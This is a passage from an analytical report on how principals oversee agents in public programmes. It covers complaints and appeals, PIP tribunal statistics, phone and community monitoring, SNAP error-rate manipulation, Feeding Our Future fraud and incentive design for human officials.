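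Certifiers can still compete if the principal chooses between them. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than the researchers could assign plants to, even though their work would be back-checked. The flat fee was at the high end of the market rate, which probably attracted them. A regulator in that position can stop assigning work to the auditors who do worst in back-checks, because others are available to replace them.

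## Complaints, appeals and reports from the people affected

Back-checks and planted cases cost money, because the principal has to send someone to look. Clients already know some of what these checks would find. A claimant knows if an assessor ignored a medical letter, and a farmer knows whether a grant arrived. The principal can learn this through complaints and appeals, but only when clients have a reason to share it.

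### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that the US Congress only seemed to neglect its supervision of federal agencies because it preferred responding to complaints ("fire alarms") to looking for problems itself ("police patrols"). Congress gave citizens and interest groups the means to find out what an agency was doing and to challenge it, and stepped in when they objected.

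One reason to use complaints is that they can find errors at a lower cost to a ministry than random audits. Suppose a ministry makes 10,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong, and examining a decision costs £200. A random audit of 500 decisions costs £100,000 and finds about 10 errors, at £10,000 each. If 100 people with wrong decisions complain, along with 100 whose decisions were right, examining all 200 complaints costs £40,000 and finds 100 errors, at £400 each. If each complainant also spends £150 worth of time on the complaint, clients bear a further £30,000 of the cost, which doesn't appear in the ministry's budget.

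Politicians also gain more from alarms than from patrols. A member of Congress who sorts out a voter's complaint can expect some gratitude, while few voters notice a patrol that found nothing wrong.

### Errors that nobody reports

Complaints and appeals reveal only errors that somebody wants to correct. Suppose an agency decides 1,000 claims, wrongly refusing 60 and wrongly granting 40. If 30% of the people wrongly refused appeal, and all of them win, the appeals reveal 18 errors. They reveal none of the 40 wrongful awards, because the people receiving the money have no reason to complain. Judging by appeals alone, the agency would estimate its error rate at 1.8%, when the true rate is 10%.

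Suppose officials then start approving most doubtful claims to avoid losing appeals. Wrongful refusals fall to 20 and wrongful awards rise to 130. Successful appeals fall from 18 to 6, so the officials appear to have improved, although total errors have risen from 100 to 150.

Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, modelled this temptation. An official collects evidence on whether a client qualifies, and the evidence is right with probability q. The official incurs a penalty D if an investigation shows that the decision was wrong. Superiors investigate a complaint with probability r₁, and an award that nobody has complained about with probability r₀.

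Suppose the evidence points to refusal. An official who refuses will be wrong with probability 1 − q, and the client will then complain, so the expected penalty is (1 − q)·r₁·D. An official who grants the claim anyway will be wrong with probability q, but the client will stay quiet, so the expected penalty is q·r₀·D. Honest refusal is the safer choice only if

q·r₀ ≥ (1 − q)·r₁

The penalty D appears on both sides and cancels out, so making it harsher does not help. If the evidence is right 80% of the time and superiors investigate every complaint, they must also investigate at least a quarter of the awards without complaints to keep officials honest. If they can check only 5% of those awards, they must ignore four in five complaints.

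Prendergast concludes that some familiar faults of bureaucracies may be sensible responses to this problem. An organisation may ignore legitimate complaints and spend time examining cases that seem to need no attention. It may also take longer over decisions, because an official with better evidence has less to fear from refusing. If q rises from 80% to 90%, the share of quiet awards that superiors must check falls from 25% to 11%. These responses also mean that clients wait longer and superiors correct too few wrongful refusals.

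The argument holds only if officials fear investigation and clients want something that the principal would not always give them. Prendergast (2002), in *Consumers and Agency Problems*, found that complaints improve decisions when clients and the principal want the same thing. Parents who complain about an absent teacher want what the education ministry wants, but a suspect who complains about an arrest may not share the public's interest in it. As an example of officials becoming timid, Prendergast quotes a press report from 2000 that US tax investigations had dropped sharply after Congress increased its oversight of the tax agency, because auditors feared for their jobs.

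### Appeals against disability decisions

PIP claimants can appeal to a tribunal only after DWP has reconsidered its decision. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) tracks the initial decisions DWP made after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025.

| Stage | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Initial decisions | 3.6 million |
| Requests for reconsideration | 710,000, or 20% of decisions |
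| Reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% of those completed |
| Appeals | 7% of decisions |
| Appeals that DWP conceded before a hearing | 19% of appeals |
| Decisions that a tribunal overturned | 65% of those it heard, or 3% of all initial decisions |

Neither the 65% that critics of PIP tend to quote nor the 3% that ministers tend to quote is the error rate. The 65% covers only decisions that reached a tribunal hearing, which are probably worse than average because claimants with strong cases are more likely to persist that far. The 3% leaves out people who gave up and errors that DWP corrected itself. Reconsiderations, concessions and hearings together changed roughly 7% of the decisions, and this figure may grow because some claimants were still appealing when DWP compiled it.

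According to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), the tribunal received 46,000 social security and child support appeals between April and June 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. About 27,000 of them concerned PIP. The tribunal overturned 67% of the PIP decisions it heard, one percentage point more than a year earlier. Across all benefits, 129,000 cases were open at the end of June, though a data fault may have inflated this figure by 5,000. The tribunal took an average of 37 weeks to close a case.

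DWP's figures suggest two reasons for the rise. The share of new PIP claims that led to an award fell from 43% to 37% in the year to April 2026, so more people had a refusal to challenge. DWP also completed 42% more reconsiderations in the latest quarter than a year earlier, which allowed many claimants to appeal.

Tom Loosemore of the consultancy Public Digital says in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* that AI tools now help people write appeals, and that benefit appeals have risen by over 60% since the first such tools appeared in 2022. The tools' arrival doesn't explain the timing of the rise well, because the number of appeals was fairly stable from 2022 until the autumn of 2025. But his broader point that AI makes appealing easier is sound, and it matters for Prendergast's model. A complaint is informative to the principal only if people with weak cases seldom make one. If appealing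 takes no effort, everyone who has lost a claim may appeal, and the tribunal will have to find the strong cases itself.

These figures give no sign that fear of appeals is making PIP assessors generous, since awards became less common while appeals rose. Appeals also don't uncover wrongful awards, so DWP looks for those with a police patrol, examining random samples of benefit payments to estimate how much it pays in error. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) notes that the benefits measured this way, including PIP, made up 91% of that year's benefit spending. The samples can also identify people who are paid too little. But a claimant who is refused outright has no payment to sample, so both checks are likely to miss someone who is wrongly refused and never appeals.

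### What reaches the assessor

Appeals prevent later mistakes only if assessors hear about them and have a reason to care. The tribunal sends DWP a notice of each decision. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the law reform charity JUSTICE, explains that since 2013 these notices have included a summary of reasons so that DWP could see where it needed to improve. In PIP cases, they also list the points the tribunal awarded for each activity.

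DWP records only one reason for each appeal it loses. Benefits and Work's *Only one in a hundred PIP appeals won on new claimant evidence* reports that, from 2021 to September 2023, the tribunal reached a different conclusion on substantially the same facts in 58% of cases, the claimant's spoken evidence was decisive in 34%, and new written evidence was the reason in only 1%. Davies (2024), who supplied the figures in the ministerial answer *Personal Independence Payment*, cautioned that they came from a complicated match of unpublished data.

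Even so, they fit badly with an earlier minister's statement to Parliament. Newton (2018), in *Personal Independence Payment*, said that tribunals most often overturned decisions because of spoken evidence or written evidence that DWP had not seen, and that a different conclusion did not prove an earlier error. The second point is fair, since two careful people can score the same claimant differently. But if that were the whole explanation, tribunals should lower scores about as often as they raise them in comparable cases. Because claimants choose which decisions to appeal, the published figures cannot show how much of the 58% is error.

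Some feedback does reach assessors. By 2018, DWP had recruited over 150 presenting officers to argue its side at hearings and report back to case managers and the assessment companies. However, Timms (2025), in *Personal Independence Payment*, put the overturn rate at 67% and said that it had been stable since 2021.

JUSTICE argued that DWP could go further and identify which assessors lose most often on appeal, because it knows who carried out each assessment. This would be difficult. DWP's *Clinical Governance Annual Report 2025 to 2026* (2026) counts 1.6 million assessments of all kinds in the year and about 5,500 active health professionals, or roughly 290 assessments each. If tribunals overturned 3% of them, a typical assessor would have about nine overturned decisions a year, and chance alone could produce anything from three to 15. The ruling would also arrive most of a year after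 the assessment, when many assessors have left. Appeals data would be more useful for comparing companies, or for finding activities that assessors in general score wrongly.

For now DWP grades the companies mainly on a random sample of assessment reports, which its auditors review each month. They check whether each report is justified and complete, but they do not see the claimant, so a convincing report of a poor assessment may pass. Complaints have little effect on the grades. The count of 238 complaints about assessors mentioned earlier is incomplete because, as DWP explained, the companies began supplying data only in January and February 2025.

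The Timms Review proposed in September 2026 that complaints should count in measuring each company's performance. This would give the companies a reason to take complaints seriously, but also to please claimants, which is the problem Prendergast described. The government has not yet decided whether to adopt the proposal. When the final report was published in November, the government accepted two of its recommendations, on faster awards for people with severe conditions and fewer repeat reviews, according to FE News' *Timms Review Deep Dive* (2026).

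### Phoning the farmers

A principal can ask a sample of clients what happened to them without waiting for complaints, and so hear from people who would never have complained. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus, Sukhtankar and Weaver, 2021) tested this in the Indian state of Telangana. In 2018 the state began paying farmers a grant based on how much land they owned, and the programme transferred nearly a billion dollars to 5.7 million farmers. Local agriculture officials handed out the cheques, and some farmers never got theirs.

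In randomly chosen areas, officials learned beforehand that the government would phone farmers to measure how well the money had been distributed. The number of farmers who did not receive their money was 7.8% lower than in other areas, so of every 1,000 farmers who would have missed out, 78 were paid. The improvement was small, but phone calls are so cheap that the monitoring cost 3.6 cents for each additional dollar that reached a farmer.

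The calls suited this programme because the farmers and the government both wanted the cheques to arrive, so a farmer who had not received one had good reason to say so. Calls would have been much less useful for finding people who had received money for land they did not own.

Governments can also use phone surveys to compare officials, within limits. If an official delivers 80% of the cheques and the government phones 100 of the farmers, the estimate will usually be within eight points of 80%. That is precise enough to identify an official who delivers only half the cheques, but not to rank officials with middling delivery rates.

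### Community monitoring in Uganda

Reports can also go straight to the staff who provide a service. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) describes a trial involving 50 rural health clinics in Uganda. For 25 of the clinics, chosen at random, local organisations gave nearby villagers a report card on their clinic's performance and held meetings where villagers and staff agreed on improvements. The villagers were then supposed to monitor the clinic. A year later, use of these clinics was about 20% higher than in the comparison group, and deaths among children under five were a third lower.

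Few public programmes achieve so much, and the study encouraged many attempts to copy it. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson ran a version closely modelled on it at 376 health centres in 16 Ugandan districts, and surveyed more than 14,000 households. The quality of treatment and patients' satisfaction improved modestly. They found no effect on how many people used the centres or on child deaths, and no evidence that villagers monitored staff more.

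The larger study deserves more weight. The first had only 25 clinics on each side, so it could detect only large effects, and a statistically significant result from an experiment that small is likely to be an overestimate. Child mortality in Uganda also roughly halved in the decade between the studies, which left fewer deaths for better clinics to prevent, so the first result may have been partly real when and where it was measured. But a ministry planning such a scheme now should expect something closer to the second result, which is also consistent with Olken's finding that inviting Indonesian villagers to accountability meetings barely reduced missing money.

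Villagers in both countries could see problems but could not dismiss anyone. A complaint works only if someone higher up acts on it, and that person may be corrupt too. *Consumers' Complaints, the Nature of Corruption, and Social Welfare* (2013) models victims who report corrupt officials to supervisors, some of whom are themselves corrupt. In some cases in the model, adding honest supervisors helps only once there are enough of them.

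### Retaliation

People who depend on an official may be afraid to report that official. A farmer will need the same agriculture officer next season, and an employee who reports a manager may lose their job. A lack of complaints can therefore mean either that officials are behaving well or that people fear retaliation.

Promising to act on every report can increase the risk of retaliation. If a principal investigates only when someone complains, the agent can infer from any investigation that someone has reported them, and in a small office can often guess who. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, showed that the principal should make its response less informative by sometimes investigating without a complaint and sometimes not acting on one. The agent then cannot be sure that an investigation followed a report, and has less reason to punish anyone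 for reporting.

A survey can protect people in a similar way. Suppose that a computer changes a random fraction g of the "no" answers to "yes" before anyone sees them. If a true share s of people would report a problem, the share of recorded complaints is

y = s + (1 − s)·g

and the principal can recover the true share from

s = (y − g)/(1 − g)

If g = 20% and 28% of people are recorded as complaining, 10% actually complained. Only 36% of the recorded complaints are real, so each person recorded as complaining can plausibly deny having done so. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested this method in phone surveys of workers at a garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. Reports of physical harassment were 290% higher than in an ordinary survey, and reports of sexual harassment were 271% higher.

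With this method, the principal learns how common a problem is and which managers or offices have most of it, but cannot punish anyone based on a single recorded complaint. It would need to follow up with an audit.

### Feeding Our Future

In Minnesota, an agent under suspicion retaliated against its supervisor. The US government pays for free meals for children in poor areas, and state education departments run the programmes. Local sites serve the meals. A sponsor, often a charity, vouches for the sites, submits their claims and passes on the money, keeping up to 10–15% for administration. The sponsor therefore checks the claims but also earns more as it approves more of them. With a 10% share, it would earn $100,000 by approving a false claim of $1 million and nothing by reporting it.

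Feeding Our Future was one such sponsor. During the pandemic the federal government let sites hand out takeaway meals and suspended some in-person inspections. The money passing through Feeding Our Future rose from about $3.4 million in 2019 to nearly $200 million in 2021. Many of its sites claimed to feed thousands of children a day but served few meals or none, and some supported their claims with lists of invented names. Prosecutors also found that site operators had paid kickbacks to the charity's staff.

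This was close to the worst case for oversight that relies on complaints, because some of the children were invented and the real ones did not know that anyone had claimed for meals on their behalf. Minnesota's Legislative Auditor, who investigates state agencies for the legislature, reported in June 2024 that the education department had still received more than 30 complaints about Feeding Our Future or its sites between 2018 and 2021. The department failed to investigate some of them properly, and at times asked Feeding Our Future to look into complaints about itself. There were also warnings about the British insulation scheme described later, but officials acted on them too late.

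In 2020 the department became suspicious of Feeding Our Future's growth and held up its applications for new sites. The charity sued and accused the department of racial discrimination, since many of the sites served East African immigrants. The department stopped payments in March 2021 but resumed them after a court hearing in April. Officials said the court had left them no choice, but the judge later said the court had never ordered them to pay. The Legislative Auditor found that the threat of lawsuits and bad publicity had affected how the department used its powers, and concluded that the department's inadequate oversight had created opportunities for fraud. The department replied that its oversight had met the applicable standards and that it had alerted the FBI.

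It did so in April 2021, but the FBI did not search Feeding Our Future's offices until January 2022. Prosecutors brought the first charges that September and put the fraud at $250 million. In March 2025 a jury convicted the charity's founder, Aimee Bock, on every count, and in August a judge sentenced another organiser, Abdiaziz Farah, to 28 years in prison. By the end of 2025 prosecutors had charged 78 people and won more than 50 convictions, most of them through guilty pleas. The delay was expensive, because at the average rate for 2021 about $16 million a month went through the charity while the state and the FBI decided what to do.

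## Paying agents by results and letting them report the results

Feeding Our Future's income rose with the value of the claims it approved, whether or not anyone ate the meals. A principal can try to avoid this by paying for what it wants, such as accurate decisions. But agents may then neglect work they aren't paid for, and those who report their own results can make them look better without improving their work. Both problems have occurred in food assistance in the United States.

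### Paying for one task among several

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how strongly to reward an agent who has several tasks when the principal can measure only some of them. In their main example, teaching, test scores measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher whose pay depends on them will spend more time on basic skills and less on the rest.

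Let B₁ be the value to the principal of another hour on the measured task, and B₂ the value of another hour on the unmeasured one. Let k be the time that the agent takes from the unmeasured task for each extra hour on the measured one. For an agent who doesn't mind risk, the best reward for an hour's worth of measured output is

reward = B₁ − k·B₂

Suppose B₁ is £30 and B₂ is £40. If the tasks do not compete for time (k = 0), the best reward is £30. If each extra hour on the measured task takes 15 minutes from the other (k = 0.25), the best reward falls to £20. At 45 minutes it is zero, and beyond that even a small bonus does more harm than good. The full formula divides this reward by a number that grows with the agent's dislike of risk and the random error in the measure, so the incentive should be weaker when the measure is noisier.

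The result assumes that agents do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, as most teachers do. If the unmeasured task is essential and the agent must divide the same time between both tasks, a fixed wage is best, even when the principal can measure the other task perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. With a bonus, the builder would rush the parts of the job that the homeowner cannot judge.

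Rewards also encourage agents to falsify the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a geography teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. They note that whoever pays the agent should also weaken the reward when the agent can manipulate the measure.

Suppose an agency can lower its reported error rate by training its staff or by doctoring its reports. With either method, the cost of the next point rises in proportion to the points already gained that way, but for the same number of points, training costs four times as much as doctoring. The agency will use both until the next point costs the same either way, so it will fake four points for every point of real improvement. Doubling the reward doubles both the real and the faked points, so the ratio stays the same. To change the ratio, the principal has to make doctoring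 harder or training cheaper.

### How SNAP counts its errors

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps about 36 million people to buy food. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has always paid for the benefits, while the states decide who qualifies and for how much. A state that pays too much therefore wastes federal money. To give states a reason to be careful, the federal government rewards or penalises them according to their error rates:

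error rate = (overpayments + underpayments)/total benefits

The error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together, so a state that pays one household $100 too much and another $100 too little has made $200 of errors. Most errors are honest mistakes by caseworkers or households, so the rate does not measure fraud.

USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* describes a two-tier system for measuring the rate. Each state draws a random sample of its cases every month, and its reviewers interview the households and check their circumstances. Together, the states review about 50,000 cases a year. USDA then re-reviews about half of those cases and combines the two sets of findings statistically to calculate each state's rate.

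The state decides claims as an agent and also checks its own decisions. It had a financial stake in the results of those checks. Between 2004 and 2015, USDA awarded more than $220 million in bonuses to states with the lowest or most improved error rates and imposed almost $27 million in penalties on poor performers, according to a 2015 audit by the department's Office of Inspector General.

### How states made errors disappear

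The auditors visited eight states, and all eight had used private consultants or committees to remove errors from the count. The consultants taught state reviewers who found an error to keep looking until they found something to offset it. In one case, a household had received too much because it had under-reported its income, and the reviewer helped it identify prescription costs that it had never declared. Another reviewer collected more payslips than usual and averaged them, which cut an error from $91 to $74. Errors below a threshold ($38 in 2015) did not count, so a small reduction could sometimes remove an error from the count.

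USDA encouraged reviewers to make extra checks to get a case right, so each of these steps could look like diligence. The bias came from taking them only when reviewers had found an error. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 cases, of which 80 contain errors. They find 60 of the errors, miss 20, and wrongly record errors in 20 correct cases, so their total of 80 happens to be right. If they then recheck only the 80 cases in which they recorded errors, they will remove the 20 false errors and report 60. Every correction is justified, but the reported error rate falls from 8% to 6% because nobody has looked for the 20 errors they missed.

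Seven of the eight states had hired consultants, and their error rates fell by an average of 55% from the year before to the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38% to 1.11%. USDA objected that the auditors had not examined other possible causes. States may also be more likely to hire a consultant after a bad year, when the rate would probably have fallen anyway. The case records are better evidence. Reviewers' efforts to offset errors cut one state's rate from 3.86% to 3.45%, and a committee cut one state's rate from 3.45% to 2.91%. These reductions are much smaller than 55%, although the states' notes on what they had done were incomplete.

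The federal re-review should have caught the bias, but it was weaker than the back-checks in Gujarat, where engineering colleges took their own measurements. USDA's reviewers relied partly on files from the states, and Wisconsin later admitted leaving information out of its files. In ten years, USDA had fully reviewed the quality control process in only three of the eight states. *Statement of Gil Harden* (Harden, 2017), testimony to the Senate, reports that auditors re-examined 60 cases and found the states' findings unsupported, questionable or inaccurate in 27 of them.

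The payments to consultants made matters worse. In Wisconsin, consultants received 15% of the state's $2.86 million bonus for 2009, or about $429,000 (Agri-Pulse, 2017). USDA also reimbursed states for half of their quality control costs, including consultants' fees, so it helped pay for the advice that misled it. Because bonuses went to the states that did best relative to others, each state that cheated put more pressure on the rest. Officials in two states told the auditors that they had hired a consultant to keep up with other states.

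### The investigation and settlements

USDA sent teams to examine every state agency. They found problems with the data in 42 of 53 agencies, and USDA could not calculate a national error rate for fiscal 2015, according to its *SNAP Payment Error Rates*. Agri-Pulse obtained internal documents and reported that USDA had found "biased practices" in all 42. According to one of those documents, USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Fiscal Year 2015 Quality Control Error Rate*, managers in Virginia and Montana had directed staff to break federal rules, and Alaska had destroyed records.

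In fiscal 2014, when the national error rate was 3.66%, eight states reported rates of 1.16% or less. Seven of them had been clients of Julie Osnes Consulting, and USDA found problems in all eight. The department published no national rate for fiscal 2015 or 2016. The first rate after the clean-up, for fiscal 2017, was 6.3%. Some of the rise may have been real, but bias had probably hidden a large share of the errors.

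Wisconsin agreed in April 2017 to pay the federal government $6,991,905. The Department of Justice's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million* lists the practices that the state admitted. Reviewers had asked households leading questions to get the answers they wanted. They had also discouraged some households from cooperating, because a state could drop uncooperative households from the sample. Some employees had written down the consultants' instructions because they felt the instructions "lacked integrity" and expected USDA to find out. Years of federal re-reviews had not exposed these practices, but a whistleblower's complaint about a consultant's work in one state helped to start the investigation.

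Other settlements followed, with no admission or finding of liability. In June 2019, Julie Osnes and the firm agreed to pay $751,571, according to the Department of Justice's *Consultant Agrees to Pay $751,571 to Settle False Claims Act Liability*. The department's *Texas Health and Human Services Commission Agrees to Pay Over $15 Million* announced the Texas settlement that December. By 2021 the government had settled with eight state agencies and the consultant and recovered more than $67 million, according to the department's *Tennessee Department of Human Services Agrees to Pay $6.8 Million*.

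### Higher stakes from 2027

Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018, but a law passed in July 2025 tied far more money to the error rate. From October 2027, the start of fiscal 2028, states with an error rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits. USDA (2026) put the national rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion of errors. Only nine states were below 6%.

*How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (Lieb, 2026) gives the example of Missouri, which had an error rate of 8.7% and pays out about $1.5 billion a year in benefits. At that rate, it would owe 10% of those benefits, or $150 million. The table shows what a state of that size would owe at other error rates.

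| Error rate | State's share of benefits | Annual cost on $1.5 billion of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | None |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | $75 million |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | $150 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $225 million |
| 13.34% or more in fiscal 2025 or 2026 | None during a temporary delay, then as above | None during the delay |

According to Public Consulting Group's *PCG Summary* (2025), a state can choose whether its 2025 or 2026 error rate determines its share for fiscal 2028, and after that its share depends on its error rate three years earlier.

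Because of the steps, a few cases can be worth millions of dollars. The 53 agencies review an average of about 940 cases each. If a typical error is half the average benefit, one such case adds about 0.05 percentage points to the error rate. With a sample of that size, Missouri would need about 14 fewer such cases to get below 8% and save $75 million. Avoiding each one would be worth over $5 million, more than the $2.86 million bonus that tempted Wisconsin to doctor a whole year's results.

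The share a state pays changes only when its error rate crosses a threshold. A state that cuts its error rate from 7.9% to 6.1% still pays 5%, and one whose rate rises from 2.5% to 5.5% still pays nothing.

Luck in sampling can also move a state across a step. Suppose 15% of households in a sample of 940 receive a wrong payment, and each error is half the average benefit. The true error rate is then 7.5%, but the measured rate could easily fall anywhere from 6.4% to 8.6%. The chance that it reaches 8%, which would double the state's bill, is about one in five. Nebraska's rate in fiscal 2025 was 5.9%, just below the first step.

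### The reward for a very high error rate

The delay gives the states with the highest error rates more time to improve, but also gives some of them a reason not to. A rate of at least 13.34% in fiscal 2025 postpones a state's payments until fiscal 2029, and a rate that high in fiscal 2026 postpones them until fiscal 2030. Alaska, at over 23%, qualified for the delay on its 2025 rate, as did Delaware, Georgia, Illinois, New Mexico, Oregon and the District of Columbia. No Kid Hungry (2025) points out that a state with a high rate only in 2026 must still pay in fiscal 2028 and is exempt only in 2029.

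A state with $1.5 billion of benefits and a 2026 error rate of 13.3% would owe $225 million for fiscal 2029, but at 13.34% it would owe nothing that year. WMAR's *Maryland among America's top 10 states with highest SNAP payment error rates* gives Maryland's 2025 rate as 13.08%, about a quarter of a point too low for the first delay. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) reports a preliminary rate of 14.61% in Florida for fiscal 2026. Florida has set aside $4 million for a vendor to find errors with AI. If its rate fell to 12%, the state would lose a year's exemption worth far more than the $4 million.

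No investigation has found that a state raised its error rate on purpose, and doing so would be politically embarrassing. But a state just above the threshold has little reason to challenge a reviewer who records a doubtful error. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September 2026, so states can no longer make that year's payments more accurate. But reviews take months, and Florida's November report covered only the period up to May. Until the reviews are complete, a state can still influence the result through how its reviewers judge the remaining cases, which is how the earlier bias arose.

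Congress may change the timetable. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* calls for a delay for every state, while Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, opposes using the farm bill to grant a delay. A general delay would remove the advantage of a very high error rate but would also postpone the reward for improving.

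### Errors that the rate leaves out

Like DWP's samples of benefit payments, the error rate covers only people who receive benefits. It does not rise if a state wrongly refuses a family, or if the family gives up because the forms are too demanding. Helping eligible people to claim is therefore the unmeasured task in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. USDA measures errors in refusals and terminations separately. The national rate was 23.27% in fiscal 2015, although that includes procedural faults such as unclear notices. This separate rate does not affect a state's share of the costs.

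A state can even lower its error rate by losing the households that are hardest to assess. Suppose 800 households have steady incomes and an error rate of 5%, while 200 have changing wages and an error rate of 30%. If all receive the same benefit, the overall rate is 10% and the state pays a 15% share. If new paperwork leads half of the households with changing wages to drop out, the overall rate falls to 7.8% and the state's share falls to 5%, even though the state is no more accurate in deciding claims.

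Truthout's *SNAP Participation Losses Far Exceed CBO's Estimates* reports that the number of people on SNAP fell by about 5.5 million in the year after the law passed, including about 2 million children. It argues that the cost shares have already led states to add paperwork and other barriers. This is plausible, because participation was on course to fall by 4.5 million in fiscal 2026, while the Congressional Budget Office had predicted a fall of 2.8 million and assumed that the cost shares would have no effect before 2028. But the same law tightened work requirements, and the office may have underestimated their effect. Having fewer recipients also does not guarantee a lower error rate. In Florida, the number of recipients fell by 22% in the year to July 2026, while the preliminary error rate rose slightly.

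### What could stop the bias returning

The most direct remedy is to take the review away from the states. A National Academy panel recommended this in 1987, because state employees were representing a federal interest that could conflict with their employer's. A 1989 study found no strong evidence that a single federal review would produce different error rates, and estimated that it would cost the federal government 16% more for the same number of cases. The inspector general replied that the study was done before states began to use consultants. USDA agreed to look at the idea again, but the two-tier system remains.

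If the states keep the review, USDA could require them to give every case the same scrutiny. Any second review would have to cover a random selection of cases, including some in which the first reviewer found no error. USDA could also take its own evidence directly from households and employers. It has given its reviewers access to an income database, so they depend less on the states' files. Since 2016, states have had to notify USDA before hiring a consultant, and USDA staff may attend the consultant's training sessions unannounced. A ban on fees that depend on the error rate would also help.

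Penalties would have to be much larger than past settlements to deter biased reviews. If a state could save $75 million by biasing its review, and USDA had a 25% chance of discovering it, the penalty would have to be at least $300 million. The whole investigation of Julie Osnes's clients recovered less than a quarter of that amount.

Congress could also replace the stepped charges with a gradual one, so that each tenth of a point in a state's error rate changes its bill by the same small amount. States would no longer have an extra incentive to get just below 6%, 8% or 10%, but every error would cost them money, whatever their error rate. The multitask model also implies that the total at stake should be lower while states measure their own errors.

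The law may instead have made real improvement harder for states to afford. Since October 2026 they have had to pay 75% of SNAP's administrative costs, up from 50%. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* notes that these costs include work to reduce errors. If training caseworkers costs $1 million, the state now pays $750,000, up from $500,000.

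### Paying per approval

Some agents earn a fee for each claim they approve, as Feeding Our Future did. During the pandemic, the US government paid private lenders this way to run the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent small businesses about $793 billion in 2020 and 2021. The government guaranteed the loans in full and forgave a loan if the business spent it mainly on wages. Lenders could generally rely on what borrowers certified about themselves.

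Lenders earned 5% of each loan of up to $350,000. In 2021 the fee for loans of up to $50,000 became $2,500 or half of the loan, whichever was less. A lender that approved a $20,000 loan earned $2,500. If the lender checked the application carefully and found it false, it earned nothing and had paid for the check. In the deterrence condition, g was $2,500 and F was close to zero unless the lender had broken the programme's own rules.

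In *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023) looked for signs of false applications, such as unregistered businesses, several businesses at one home address, implausibly high pay per employee, and job numbers that did not match the same firm's application to another government programme. Suspicious loans were concentrated among certain online lenders, known as fintechs. By 2021 the fintechs' rate of suspicious lending was four times its initial level, and their market share had grown. The government forgave suspicious loans about as often as other loans.

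These signs do not prove fraud in any one case, since a genuine sole trader may be unregistered and work from home. They are more convincing together, and seven further measures pointed to the same lenders. The fee cannot be the whole explanation, because traditional banks earned the same fees and had fewer suspicious loans. Many banks lent to customers they already knew, which made checking easier, and they had other business to lose if regulators found them careless. A fee per approval does most damage when the agent does not know the applicants and has no other business at risk.

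### Paying per recovery or refusal

An agent who earns a share of the money it recovers or refuses to pay is instead tempted to reject valid claims. Medicare's audit firms, for example, earned more by finding fault with hospital claims. Wrongful refusals are easier to discover than wrongful loans because clients have a reason to appeal, provided that they can afford to.

Suppose an agent earns £100 for each refusal and must return it if an appeal succeeds. If 30% of the people it wrongly refuses appeal, and 80% of them win, the agent returns the fee in 24% of cases and earns an average of £76 per wrongful refusal. The principal would have to add a penalty of about £317 for each successful appeal to make wrongful refusals unprofitable. A hospital with lawyers may appeal nearly every time, so a much smaller penalty would be enough. People who are ill, poor or afraid of officials may appeal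 so rarely that no reasonable penalty would be enough.

Agents can also use the threat of a bad decision to extract money. In *Tax Farming Redux*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2016) tested performance pay for property tax collectors in Punjab, Pakistan. They randomly assigned 482 tax districts to one of three bonus schemes or to none. After two years, revenue was about 10% higher where collectors could earn bonuses. The gains came from a small number of properties that collectors began to tax at their true value. Most owners paid no more tax but reported paying higher bribes, apparently because collectors who could earn a bonus demanded more to leave an assessment unchanged.

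A fixed fee per decision avoids favouring either answer, but it rewards speed.

### Inspectors who compete to meet targets

Inspectors work out of their supervisors' sight, so some labour inspectorates set them targets, encourage them to compete and have supervisors check their case files. But the inspectors write those files themselves so, much like the states in SNAP, they report the results they are judged on.

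A target for the number of violations found encourages inspectors to look for those that are easy to find. Suppose an inspector can find one missing document in a two-hour visit or uncover one case of unpaid wages in 20 hours. In a 40-hour week, the inspector can report 20 missing documents or two cases of unpaid wages. The principal could give serious cases more weight, but a case of unpaid wages would have to count ten times as much as a missing document just to make the two options equal, and the inspector often decides how serious a case is.

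Competition also discourages cooperation. An inspector who hears that a builder is using illegal labour in a colleague's area gains nothing by telling the colleague, and may fall behind if the colleague uses the information. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn against rewarding individual work when people also have to contribute to a team and nobody can tell who contributed what.

Chance distorts these rankings, as it would a ranking of PIP assessors by lost appeals. If ten equally good inspectors each find an average of 20 violations a year, the highest count in a given year will typically be about 27 and the lowest about 13. The inspector with the lowest count then learns that they could easily move up by reporting a few trivial faults.

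The principal could instead divide the work by how easily it can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give the measurable tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. An inspectorate could set targets for a team that makes routine visits and pay a fixed salary to a separate team that investigates complicated cases. The first team would still need back-checks, because its members would report their own results.

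## Tracking agents closely, or choosing agents who need less checking

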